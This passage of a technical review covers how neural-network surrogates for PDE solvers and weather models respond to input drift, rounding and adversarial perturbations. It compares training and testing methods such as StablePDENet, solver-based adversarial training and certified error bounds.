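When Lizerbram and colleagues shifted the average of every weather variable by 2% or more, the forecasts became nonsensical within a few steps. But these shifts covered the whole planet at once and were much larger than ordinary calibration drift. A 2% shift in average sea-level pressure is about 20 hectopascals, and a 2% shift in average surface temperature, measured from absolute zero, is more than 5 °C. The test shows that the network can fail when the average state is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show how the network responds to a small drift in a few instruments.

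*Investigations into the Reaction of the Pangu ML Weather Model* (Buttery, 2026) used a more realistic perturbation. Pangu was trained on ERA5, and Buttery ran forecasts from both ERA5 and the UK Met Office's own estimate of the atmosphere, which has consistent local biases near the ground relative to ERA5. These biases stayed in place and gradually shrank during the forecast. The two forecasts later diverged because of differences in large weather systems. Pangu's six-hour steps reduced the local biases better than its 24-hour steps.

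The forecasts that started from Met Office data were always further from ERA5 than those that started from ERA5 itself. This comparison favours the forecasts that started from ERA5, because ERA5 was also the reference for measuring error. Still, the local biases did not grow, which is evidence against strong amplification of this kind of input error.

### Interpolation, compression and rounding

Software can alter an input before it reaches the network. For example, interpolating a smooth curve onto a finer grid can introduce ripples that the training data did not contain. Suppose an engineer samples the broadest sine wave on the rod, with height 1, at 26 points, then connects the points with straight lines to get the 101 sensor values. The largest error is about 0.002.

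The Poisson network of Huang and colleagues had a relative error of 7.91 under crafted changes of 0.05. Scaling this down proportionally suggests that a change of 0.002 could add up to about 0.3 to the relative error. This is a worst case, because interpolation errors need not match the most harmful pattern.

Gu, Dighamber and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neural Network-based Partial Differential Equation Solver*, studied how coarse grids and compression in the training data affect Fourier neural operators. Reducing the resolution fivefold and interpolating back changed the light waves in one data set by almost 80%, but hardly affected smooth Burgers solutions. Compression had a negligible effect on the trained networks when the data kept more than 8 bits per number. Because the experiment degraded the data before training, it does not show how a network trained on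 accurate data responds to compressed inputs.

There is similar uncertainty about conventional models. In *A flexible framework for precision reduction of WRF inputs and outputs*, Wu, Wong and colleagues (2026) note that the effects of storing a regional weather model's inputs at lower precision are still poorly quantified.

The effect of rounding is easier to estimate. The estimates in the table are for input values near 1 and use the measured error growth of the Poisson and heat-equation networks. FP16 and BF16 are common 16-bit formats, and BF16 keeps fewer digits so that it can cover a wider range.

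| Number format | Largest rounding error | Largest added error, Poisson | Largest added error, heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision (32-bit) | 0.00000006 | 0.00001 | 0.0000006 |
| FP16 | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| BF16 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

These figures assume that every sensor value rounds in the most harmful direction. With random rounding in BF16, the Poisson network's added error would be at least about 0.035, roughly half its test error of 0.066. In single precision, rounding the inputs has no practical effect on either network. Turning such a rounding error into an output change of 0.01 would require a gain of about 170,000, which a rollout with a gain of 1.1 per step would reach after about 126 steps.

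The estimate covers only the rounding of inputs. A network also rounds its intermediate results, which can add larger errors.

### Accidental errors and deliberate tampering

Zhang and colleagues warn that a prediction becomes unreliable if an accidental error matches the FGSM direction. A match is less likely with more inputs. With one input, a random change has an even chance of pointing in the harmful direction. If all inputs matter equally, then by the square-root rule for random directions, a random change has about a quarter of the effect of an aligned one for the 15 coordinates of a methane molecule, but only about 1/4,500 for the 20.7 million values that FourCastNet receives. This helps explain why random changes caused noticeable errors for methane but did little harm to the weather forecasts.

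The estimate does not apply to systematic errors, such as a calibration bias or an interpolation pattern that is the same every time. These errors do not average out over repeated predictions, and the network may amplify their particular shape. Random noise of equal size is therefore a poor substitute for the errors that instruments and software introduce.

Chance gives no protection against deliberate tampering, because the attacker chooses the harmful direction. If the attacker can alter the input, the worst-case error is the relevant measure. Roy and colleagues assume that an intruder can already change readings before they reach the surrogate. They tested networks trained on simulations and did not attack a working plant. Their search for harmful changes needed only the network's predictions, so keeping the weights secret would not have been enough to prevent it.

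## Training and design methods that reduce the excess sensitivity

A useful remedy brings the network's response to an input change closer to the solver's, rather than simply making it smaller. The methods differ mainly in how they determine what the response should be. Some rerun the solver, some use the governing equation, and some just assume the response should be small.

### Limiting the gain of every layer

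The cheapest approach is to limit the norm of each weight matrix during training, for example by dividing the matrix by its largest singular value. If the product of the layer norms is $L$ and the true gain is at most $C_S$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|E(a+\delta)\| \le \|E(a)\| + (L + C_S)\,\|\delta\|.$$

This guarantee requires no solver runs and holds for every perturbation. For the rod at time 1, where the largest true gain is 0.91, a perturbation of 0.05 could increase the error of a network with $L = 1$ by at most about 0.1. But the limit is the same in all directions, so it would still allow a gain of 1 for the tenth sine wave, whose true gain is 0.00005.

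For an ill-conditioned problem, a strict limit does serious damage. Take the string at $\kappa = 3\pi + 0.1$, where the third wave has a true gain of 0.528. If the network's gain cannot exceed $L$, its error must change by at least $0.528 - L$ for each unit change in the third coefficient. In the data of Huang and colleagues, that coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.41, and the typical solution has size 0.21. This sets a floor on the root-mean-square error of any network, however well trained:

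| Limit on the gain | Smallest possible error, relative to the typical solution |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 24% |
| 0.25 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 81% |

At $\kappa = 3.5\pi$, the largest correct gain is 0.031, so a limit of 0.1 would still allow a threefold excess. A designer therefore has to know the true gain before choosing the limit. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* mentions Lipschitz-limited neural operators only as future work.

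### Retraining on the solver's answers

Sun adapted adversarial training to problems in which the correct answer moves with the input. The procedure starts from a trained network and repeats four steps:

1. Freeze the weights and take a batch of training inputs.
2. For each input, search for the perturbation that maximises the distance between the network's output and the solver's, rerunning the solver at every search step.
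3. Run the solver on the final perturbed input and use the result as the training target.
4. Update the weights on these new examples, then search again with the updated network.

If $\theta$ stands for the weights, the procedure tries to solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_a \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \|G_\theta(a+\delta) - S(a+\delta)\|^2.$$

Sun compared this with training on random smooth perturbations, using either new solver targets or the original ones. The table gives the results for the Burgers equation, averaged over 25 inputs. The middle column shows how much a new search could increase the squared error after training.

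| Training | Increase in error under attack | Largest gain of the error operator |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0092 | 2.37 |
| Crafted perturbations, solver rerun | 0.0031 | 1.27 |
| Random perturbations, solver rerun | 0.0080 | 1.55 |
| Random perturbations, original targets | 0.0428 | 4.13 |

Keeping the original targets made the network more than four times as vulnerable and raised the error on ordinary test inputs from 1.8% to 12.9%. It trained the network to ignore input changes that affect the true solution. Noise injection for rollouts also keeps the original targets, so it can do similar harm if the noise is large.

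Training on random perturbations with new solver targets is a useful control for training on crafted ones, because both give the network extra solver data. In a separate comparison at equal training time, random perturbations produced the lowest error on ordinary test inputs, 0.16%, against 0.46% for crafted perturbations. Extra data can explain the better ordinary accuracy, but it gave little protection against a search for perturbations that cause large errors. Crafted perturbations did best on 50 data sets with unfamiliar kinds of input, such as rougher noise and square waves.

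For Darcy flow, training on crafted perturbations cut the increase in error under attack by 82%, but the error on ordinary test inputs rose from 2.3% to 4.0% at equal training time, and to 4.8% when every method had made 3,000 passes through the data. Sun trained only on perturbed inputs, which probably explains the higher error on ordinary ones. On 48 of 50 unfamiliar data sets, the error fell at equal training time, often by about half. The largest gain of the error operator nearly doubled even though the search for harmful perturbations now raised the error less, so these two measures of robustness can move in opposite directions.

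### The cost of differentiating a solver

Including the solver's derivatives in the search requires only the product $J_S^{\top}e$, where $e$ is the current error, rather than the full Jacobian $J_S$. Some solvers already have an adjoint, a companion calculation that returns such products. Estimating the gradient by changing one input at a time would take 131,072 solver runs per search step on a 256 × 256 grid.

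For one Burgers input, a search step took 0.45 seconds with the solver's derivatives and 0.16 seconds without them. Memory is a bigger problem. The derivative calculation works backwards through the time steps, so it must store or recompute the state at each one. For Navier–Stokes flow, those states alone took about 1 GB per input, and the whole calculation took about 21 GB. Storing only some states and recomputing the others reduced this to about 5 GB and made each search step 16% slower.

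Even with this saving, Sun estimates that 500 passes through 1,150 Navier–Stokes inputs would take 446 days on one GPU. Sun completed six rounds of training, which lowered the error on 1,015 of 1,442 test data sets. On a three-dimensional grid with 256 points per side, the stored states would need about 250 GB per input. Darcy flow has no time steps, so the derivatives added only about 10% to its training time.

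Without an adjoint, the search cannot use the solver's derivatives. On the 50 unfamiliar Burgers data sets, leaving them out gave a mean error of 4.0%, compared with 2.3% for the full method at equal training time. A search that only moved the network's output away from its original prediction gave 4.3%, so most of the advantage came from the derivatives.

### Penalising a change in the residual

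StablePDENet, the method of Huang and colleagues, uses the governing equation instead of a solver. It searches for perturbations that increase the physics-informed loss, trains on the perturbed inputs, and adds the penalty

$$Q = \frac{\sum_q w_q\,\|r_q(a+\delta) - r_q(a)\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2 + \tau}.$$

Here $r_q$ is the residual of the equation, the boundary condition or the initial condition, $w_q$ is its weight, and $\tau = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. A perfect surrogate has zero residual at both inputs, so the penalty is zero even if its output changes a lot.

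For a linear equation $Au = a$, the residual equals $A\,E(a)$, where $E(a)$ is the network's error for input $a$, so penalising changes in the residual also penalises the excess sensitivity. The penalty is less effective near resonance, where a small change in the residual can mean a large change in the error. For a nonlinear equation, the bound on the excess sensitivity also depends on the network's overall error, so keeping the residual constant is not enough to keep the excess sensitivity low.

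The boundary terms matter in practice. In the ordinary Poisson network, the residual changed by 12.8 per unit of perturbation. If the values at the two ends of the interval had stayed fixed, the excess gain could have been at most $12.8/\pi^2$, or 1.3. It was 9.7, so the perturbation must have mainly disturbed those end values.

Huang and colleagues compared StablePDENet with ordinary physics-informed training and with adversarial training without the penalty. They perturbed each sensor value by up to 0.05 and measured the errors against recomputed solutions.

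| Problem | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | StablePDENet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Error, no perturbation | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Heat | Error, perturbed | 0.540 | 0.053 | 0.027 |
| Heat | Excess gain | 9.63 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Poisson | Error, no perturbation | 0.066 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| Poisson | Error, perturbed | 7.91 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Poisson | Excess gain | 9.71 | 0.052 | 0.026 |
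| Burgers | Error, no perturbation | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Burgers | Error, perturbed | 0.434 | 0.151 | 0.096 |
| Burgers | Excess gain | 1.38 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Training on perturbed inputs produced most of the improvement, and the penalty then roughly halved the remaining excess gain. For the heat problem, the error on unperturbed inputs nearly doubled as a result.

These results probably overstate the protection. Huang and colleagues crafted each perturbation against the ordinary network and gave the same perturbed input to all three. A search aimed at StablePDENet itself could find a more harmful perturbation. They describe the comparison as a common stability test, not a worst-case test of each network, and do not claim a global guarantee.

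The method takes little compute because it never runs a solver during training. It searched for a new batch of perturbations only once every 1,000 training steps. But the network's output must be detailed enough to calculate the residual. Sun's Burgers network returns only the final velocity, which doesn't provide the time derivative that the residual requires. Sun could calculate the residual for Darcy flow, but error under attack increased more than twice as much after training on residual-based perturbations as it did after solver-based training. That comparison did not include StablePDENet's penalty.

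### Choosing new simulations and filtering the input

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* uses a fixed budget of 600 solver runs to target the current network's weaknesses on a Burgers equation with viscosity 0.1 and 64 grid points. Training starts with 50 smooth initial velocities. In each round, a gradient-free search looks for the position and height of a smooth bump that increases the network's error, and the solver then computes the correct solutions for 20 new inputs. Some of these inputs contain harmful bumps, and at least 30–70% are ordinary smooth inputs. The smooth share rises if the error on clean inputs gets worse, a safeguard that Sun's Darcy training lacked.

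The second part of the method is a small denoising network $D$, which compresses the 64 input values to 32 numbers and expands them again. The surrogate receives the blend

$$\tilde a = w\,D(a) + (1-w)\,a,$$

where training chooses the weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The paper's combined score adds the error on clean inputs to the error on perturbed ones. (Some sums differ slightly because of rounding.)

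| Training inputs | Denoiser | Clean error | Perturbed error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | No | 3.27% | 12.15% | 15.42% |
| Smooth, plus random bumps | No | 3.97% | 4.53% | 8.49% |
| Smooth | Yes | 2.59% | 2.64% | 5.22% |
| Smooth, plus targeted bumps | No | 1.69% | 1.74% | 3.42% |
| Smooth, plus targeted bumps | Yes | 1.21% | 0.83% | 2.04% |

The perturbed error is the distance between the network's output and the solver's answer for the perturbed input, so it doesn't penalize a network for correctly changing its output when the input changes. The best network's perturbed error is lower than its clean error, which means that either the two averages cover different inputs or the search missed the worst bumps. Because the search could have chosen a bump of zero height, which would have reproduced the clean error, the true worst-case error on the same inputs can't be lower than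 the clean error.

The comparison may also favour the targeted networks because they trained for longer. They had 200 initial passes through the data, then 100 more in each of about 28 rounds, while the other networks apparently had only the initial 200. All the results come from single training runs, and the final test used the same kind of bump and the same search method as training. It did not include the fine ripples that caused large errors in other DeepONets.

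### Training on derivatives

Ordinary training compares only outputs. Derivative-informed training also compares how the outputs change along chosen input directions $v_k$:

$$\|G(a)-S(a)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k \|J_G v_k - J_S v_k\|^2.$$

Because $J_G - J_S$ is the Jacobian of the error operator, the second term penalises excess sensitivity directly. Park and colleagues used the same idea to correct the long-run behaviour of chaotic rollouts.

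O'Leary-Roseberry, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Derivative-Informed Neural Operator*, made training on derivatives practical for large inputs by compressing them, since many solutions respond strongly to only a few input patterns. They report higher accuracy for both outputs and derivatives, especially with little training data. But if the compression keeps only the patterns to which the true solution responds, training does not constrain the network's response to fine ripples unless the network also removes those ripples from its input.

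*Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator* (Yao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extended derivative-informed training to Fourier neural operators. Researchers usually calculate $J_S v_k$ for each training input in advance, and each direction $v_k$ takes about as much computation as another solver run. For nonlinear equations, the full calculation can take hours to days and tens of gigabytes of storage.

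Yang, Lu and Mou (2026), in *Derivative-Informed Training of Neural Operators On-the-Fly via Sketched Tangent Consistency*, avoid these calculations by differentiating the governing equation. If the equation is $F(u,a) = 0$, the true response $J_S v$ satisfies

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\,J_S v + \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\,v = 0.$$

One training method substitutes the network's response $J_G v$ for the true response in an equation whose left side should equal zero, and penalises any difference from zero. For very small perturbations, this penalty is essentially the same as StablePDENet's, except that it uses four random directions per training input instead of one crafted direction.

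The table gives their results for the largest training set on each problem. The derivative error is the average relative error in the response to random directions.

| Problem | Output error, ordinary training | Derivative error, ordinary | Derivative error, calculated in advance | Derivative error, from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz | 2.1% | 12.2% | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| Nonlinear diffusion | 3.0% | 10.9% | 3.8% | 6.1% |
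| Burgers | 0.58% | 182% | 178% | 74% |
| Allen–Cahn (separation of two phases) | 0.27% | 10.8% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Navier–Stokes | 0.26% | 0.50% | 0.25% | 0.28% |

The Burgers network had an output error of 0.58% and a derivative error of 182%. Testing only the outputs would not have revealed the derivative error, although an error above 100% can still be small in absolute terms if the true response is nearly zero. Even the best method left a derivative error of 74%. Yang and colleagues did not search for worst-case perturbations, so the table shows better derivatives on average but does not bound the largest excess gain.

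Training took about 5 times as long for Burgers' equation. For Navier–Stokes, it took 8 times as long with derivatives calculated in advance and 17 times as long with the equation. *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) also reports lower errors in outputs and derivatives for two-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow, with 512 to 4,096 training samples.

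Near resonance, the equation-based penalty becomes hard to minimise. At $\kappa = 3\pi + 0.1$, the left side of the string's equation multiplies the third wave by 1.9 and the tenth by 896. Because the penalty squares the residual, an error in the tenth wave counts about 220,000 times as much as an equal error in the third, although the third has the largest true response. For their Helmholtz problem, Yang and colleagues instead ran five steps of an iterative solver to estimate the correct response and trained the network to match the estimate.

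### Removing input patterns that training did not cover

If the training inputs occupy only a few dimensions, a fixed filter can remove all other components before they reach the network. For the Poisson network trained on cubic loads, the filter would replace the 100 sensor readings with the values of the best-fitting cubic. The network would then not respond to perturbations outside the space of cubics, so its excess gain in those directions would equal the true gain, which is at most 0.10 for this equation. Independent sensor noise would also shrink to a fifth, because only 4 of its 100 dimensions would remain.

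The filter has to keep every pattern that matters to the true solution. For the string near resonance, removing the third wave would remove most of the correct answer. For two rods pressed together, a filter that keeps only broad waves would smooth out the temperature jump. This smoothing would hardly affect the solution at time 1 but would make it wrong just after contact. If the filter removes a large amount of an input, that is a simple warning that the input is unlike the training data.

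*Beyond Uniform Sampling* uses a learned filter to denoise the input, but part of the original input bypasses the filter, so it can't guarantee that small input changes are removed. POD-DeepONet restricts the output to combinations of a few fixed patterns, which gives even weaker protection unless the coefficients of those patterns are also limited.

### Certified error bounds

A certificate is a computer-checked bound on the error. For physics-informed networks, deriving one usually starts with bounding the residual at every point instead of averaging it over sampled points.

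*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) works through an example for $-u'' = f$ on the interval from 0 to 1. The method divides the interval into 10,000 pieces and bounds the residual on each piece using interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The root-mean-square residual at the 50 training points was about 0.019, but the guaranteed bound was 0.077. The residual rose steeply near both ends, which the average did not show. If the network's values at the two ends are exactly right, the solution error for this equation is at most one eighth of the largest residual, or about 0.0096.

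Other work extends this to harder equations:

- Tanaka and Yatabe (2026), in *Learn and Verify*, calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits for the solutions of nonlinear ordinary differential equations, including some whose solutions become infinite in finite time.
- Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, turns a verified residual bound into limits on the best achievable cost in a control problem. A small average residual did not suffice for the related control equation that Wang and colleagues studied.
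- *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) combines verified bounds on the equation, initial and boundary residuals into a bound on the solution error.
- *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) gives an error interval at each point for networks built on a mesh. It treats the error of the mesh itself separately.

These certificates apply to one solution at a time, so each perturbed input needs its own. Interval arithmetic could in principle cover a whole range of inputs at once, but the bounds get looser as the ranges widen, and splitting the range of each of the rod's 101 sensors in half would create $2^{101}$ cases to check.

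### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it controls | What it leaves open | Largest test described above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on layer norms | An estimate of the true gain | The network's gain everywhere | Wrong responses below the limit; correct responses above it | None for neural operators |
| Solver-based adversarial training | A solver, preferably with an adjoint | Error at the perturbations it finds | Other perturbations; ordinary accuracy | 2D Navier–Stokes, six rounds |
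| StablePDENet | A differentiable equation | Change in the residual along crafted perturbations | Perturbations crafted against the trained network; weak control near resonance | 1D equations, about 100 sensors |
| Targeted simulations with a denoiser | A solver | Error for one family of smooth bumps | Fine ripples and other searches | 1D Burgers, 64 points |
| Derivative-informed training | Linearised solver runs, or a differentiable equation | Derivatives in sampled directions at training inputs | Other directions and larger perturbations | 2D Navier–Stokes |
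| Input filter | Knowledge of which patterns matter | Response to removed patterns | Response to the remaining patterns | Not tested separately |
| Certified bounds | An equation, a verified residual bound and a stability estimate | Error of one solution | Other inputs | Mostly small problems |

For a new surrogate, an input filter is a sensible first step if the physics justifies it, because it adds almost no computation. Solver-based training corrects the excess sensitivity most directly when there is enough computing time for the solver runs. A network that uses any of these methods still needs to be tested.

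### Testing a surrogate against its solver

The following procedure measures excess sensitivity for a finished surrogate:

1. **Choose realistic limits.** State the norm, the size and the permitted shapes of the perturbations. Include sensor noise, a shared calibration shift and interpolation errors if they can occur in use.
2. **Search against the final network.** Craft perturbations for the network that people will actually use, with several starting points and more than one search method. If possible, rerun the solver during the search and include its derivatives.
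3. **Run both models at both inputs.** This gives $G(a)$, $G(a+\delta)$, $S(a)$ and $S(a+\delta)$.
4. **Compare the responses.** Calculate the true gain, the network's gain and the excess gain, and report the error before and after the perturbation as well.
5. **Check the solver.** Repeat some runs with a finer grid or stricter tolerance. If each solver run has an error of 0.00001 and the perturbation has size 0.0001, solver error alone can add 0.2 to the measured excess gain.
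6. **Repeat the test.** Use several inputs, perturbation sizes and separately trained copies of the network.

StablePDENet's heat results show why step 4 needs all three gains. The true gain was 0.11, the network's gain was 0.30 and the excess gain was 0.32. If the network's response had had the right shape but been too large, the excess gain would have been 0.19. The higher value suggests that the network's response had almost nothing in common with the true one, even though the perturbed error was only 2.7%.

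If the solver is too slow to run inside the search, it can still be used afterwards to check the most harmful candidates. These candidates should come from several different searches, because Sun's Burgers network looked stable under searches that used only the network's own output.
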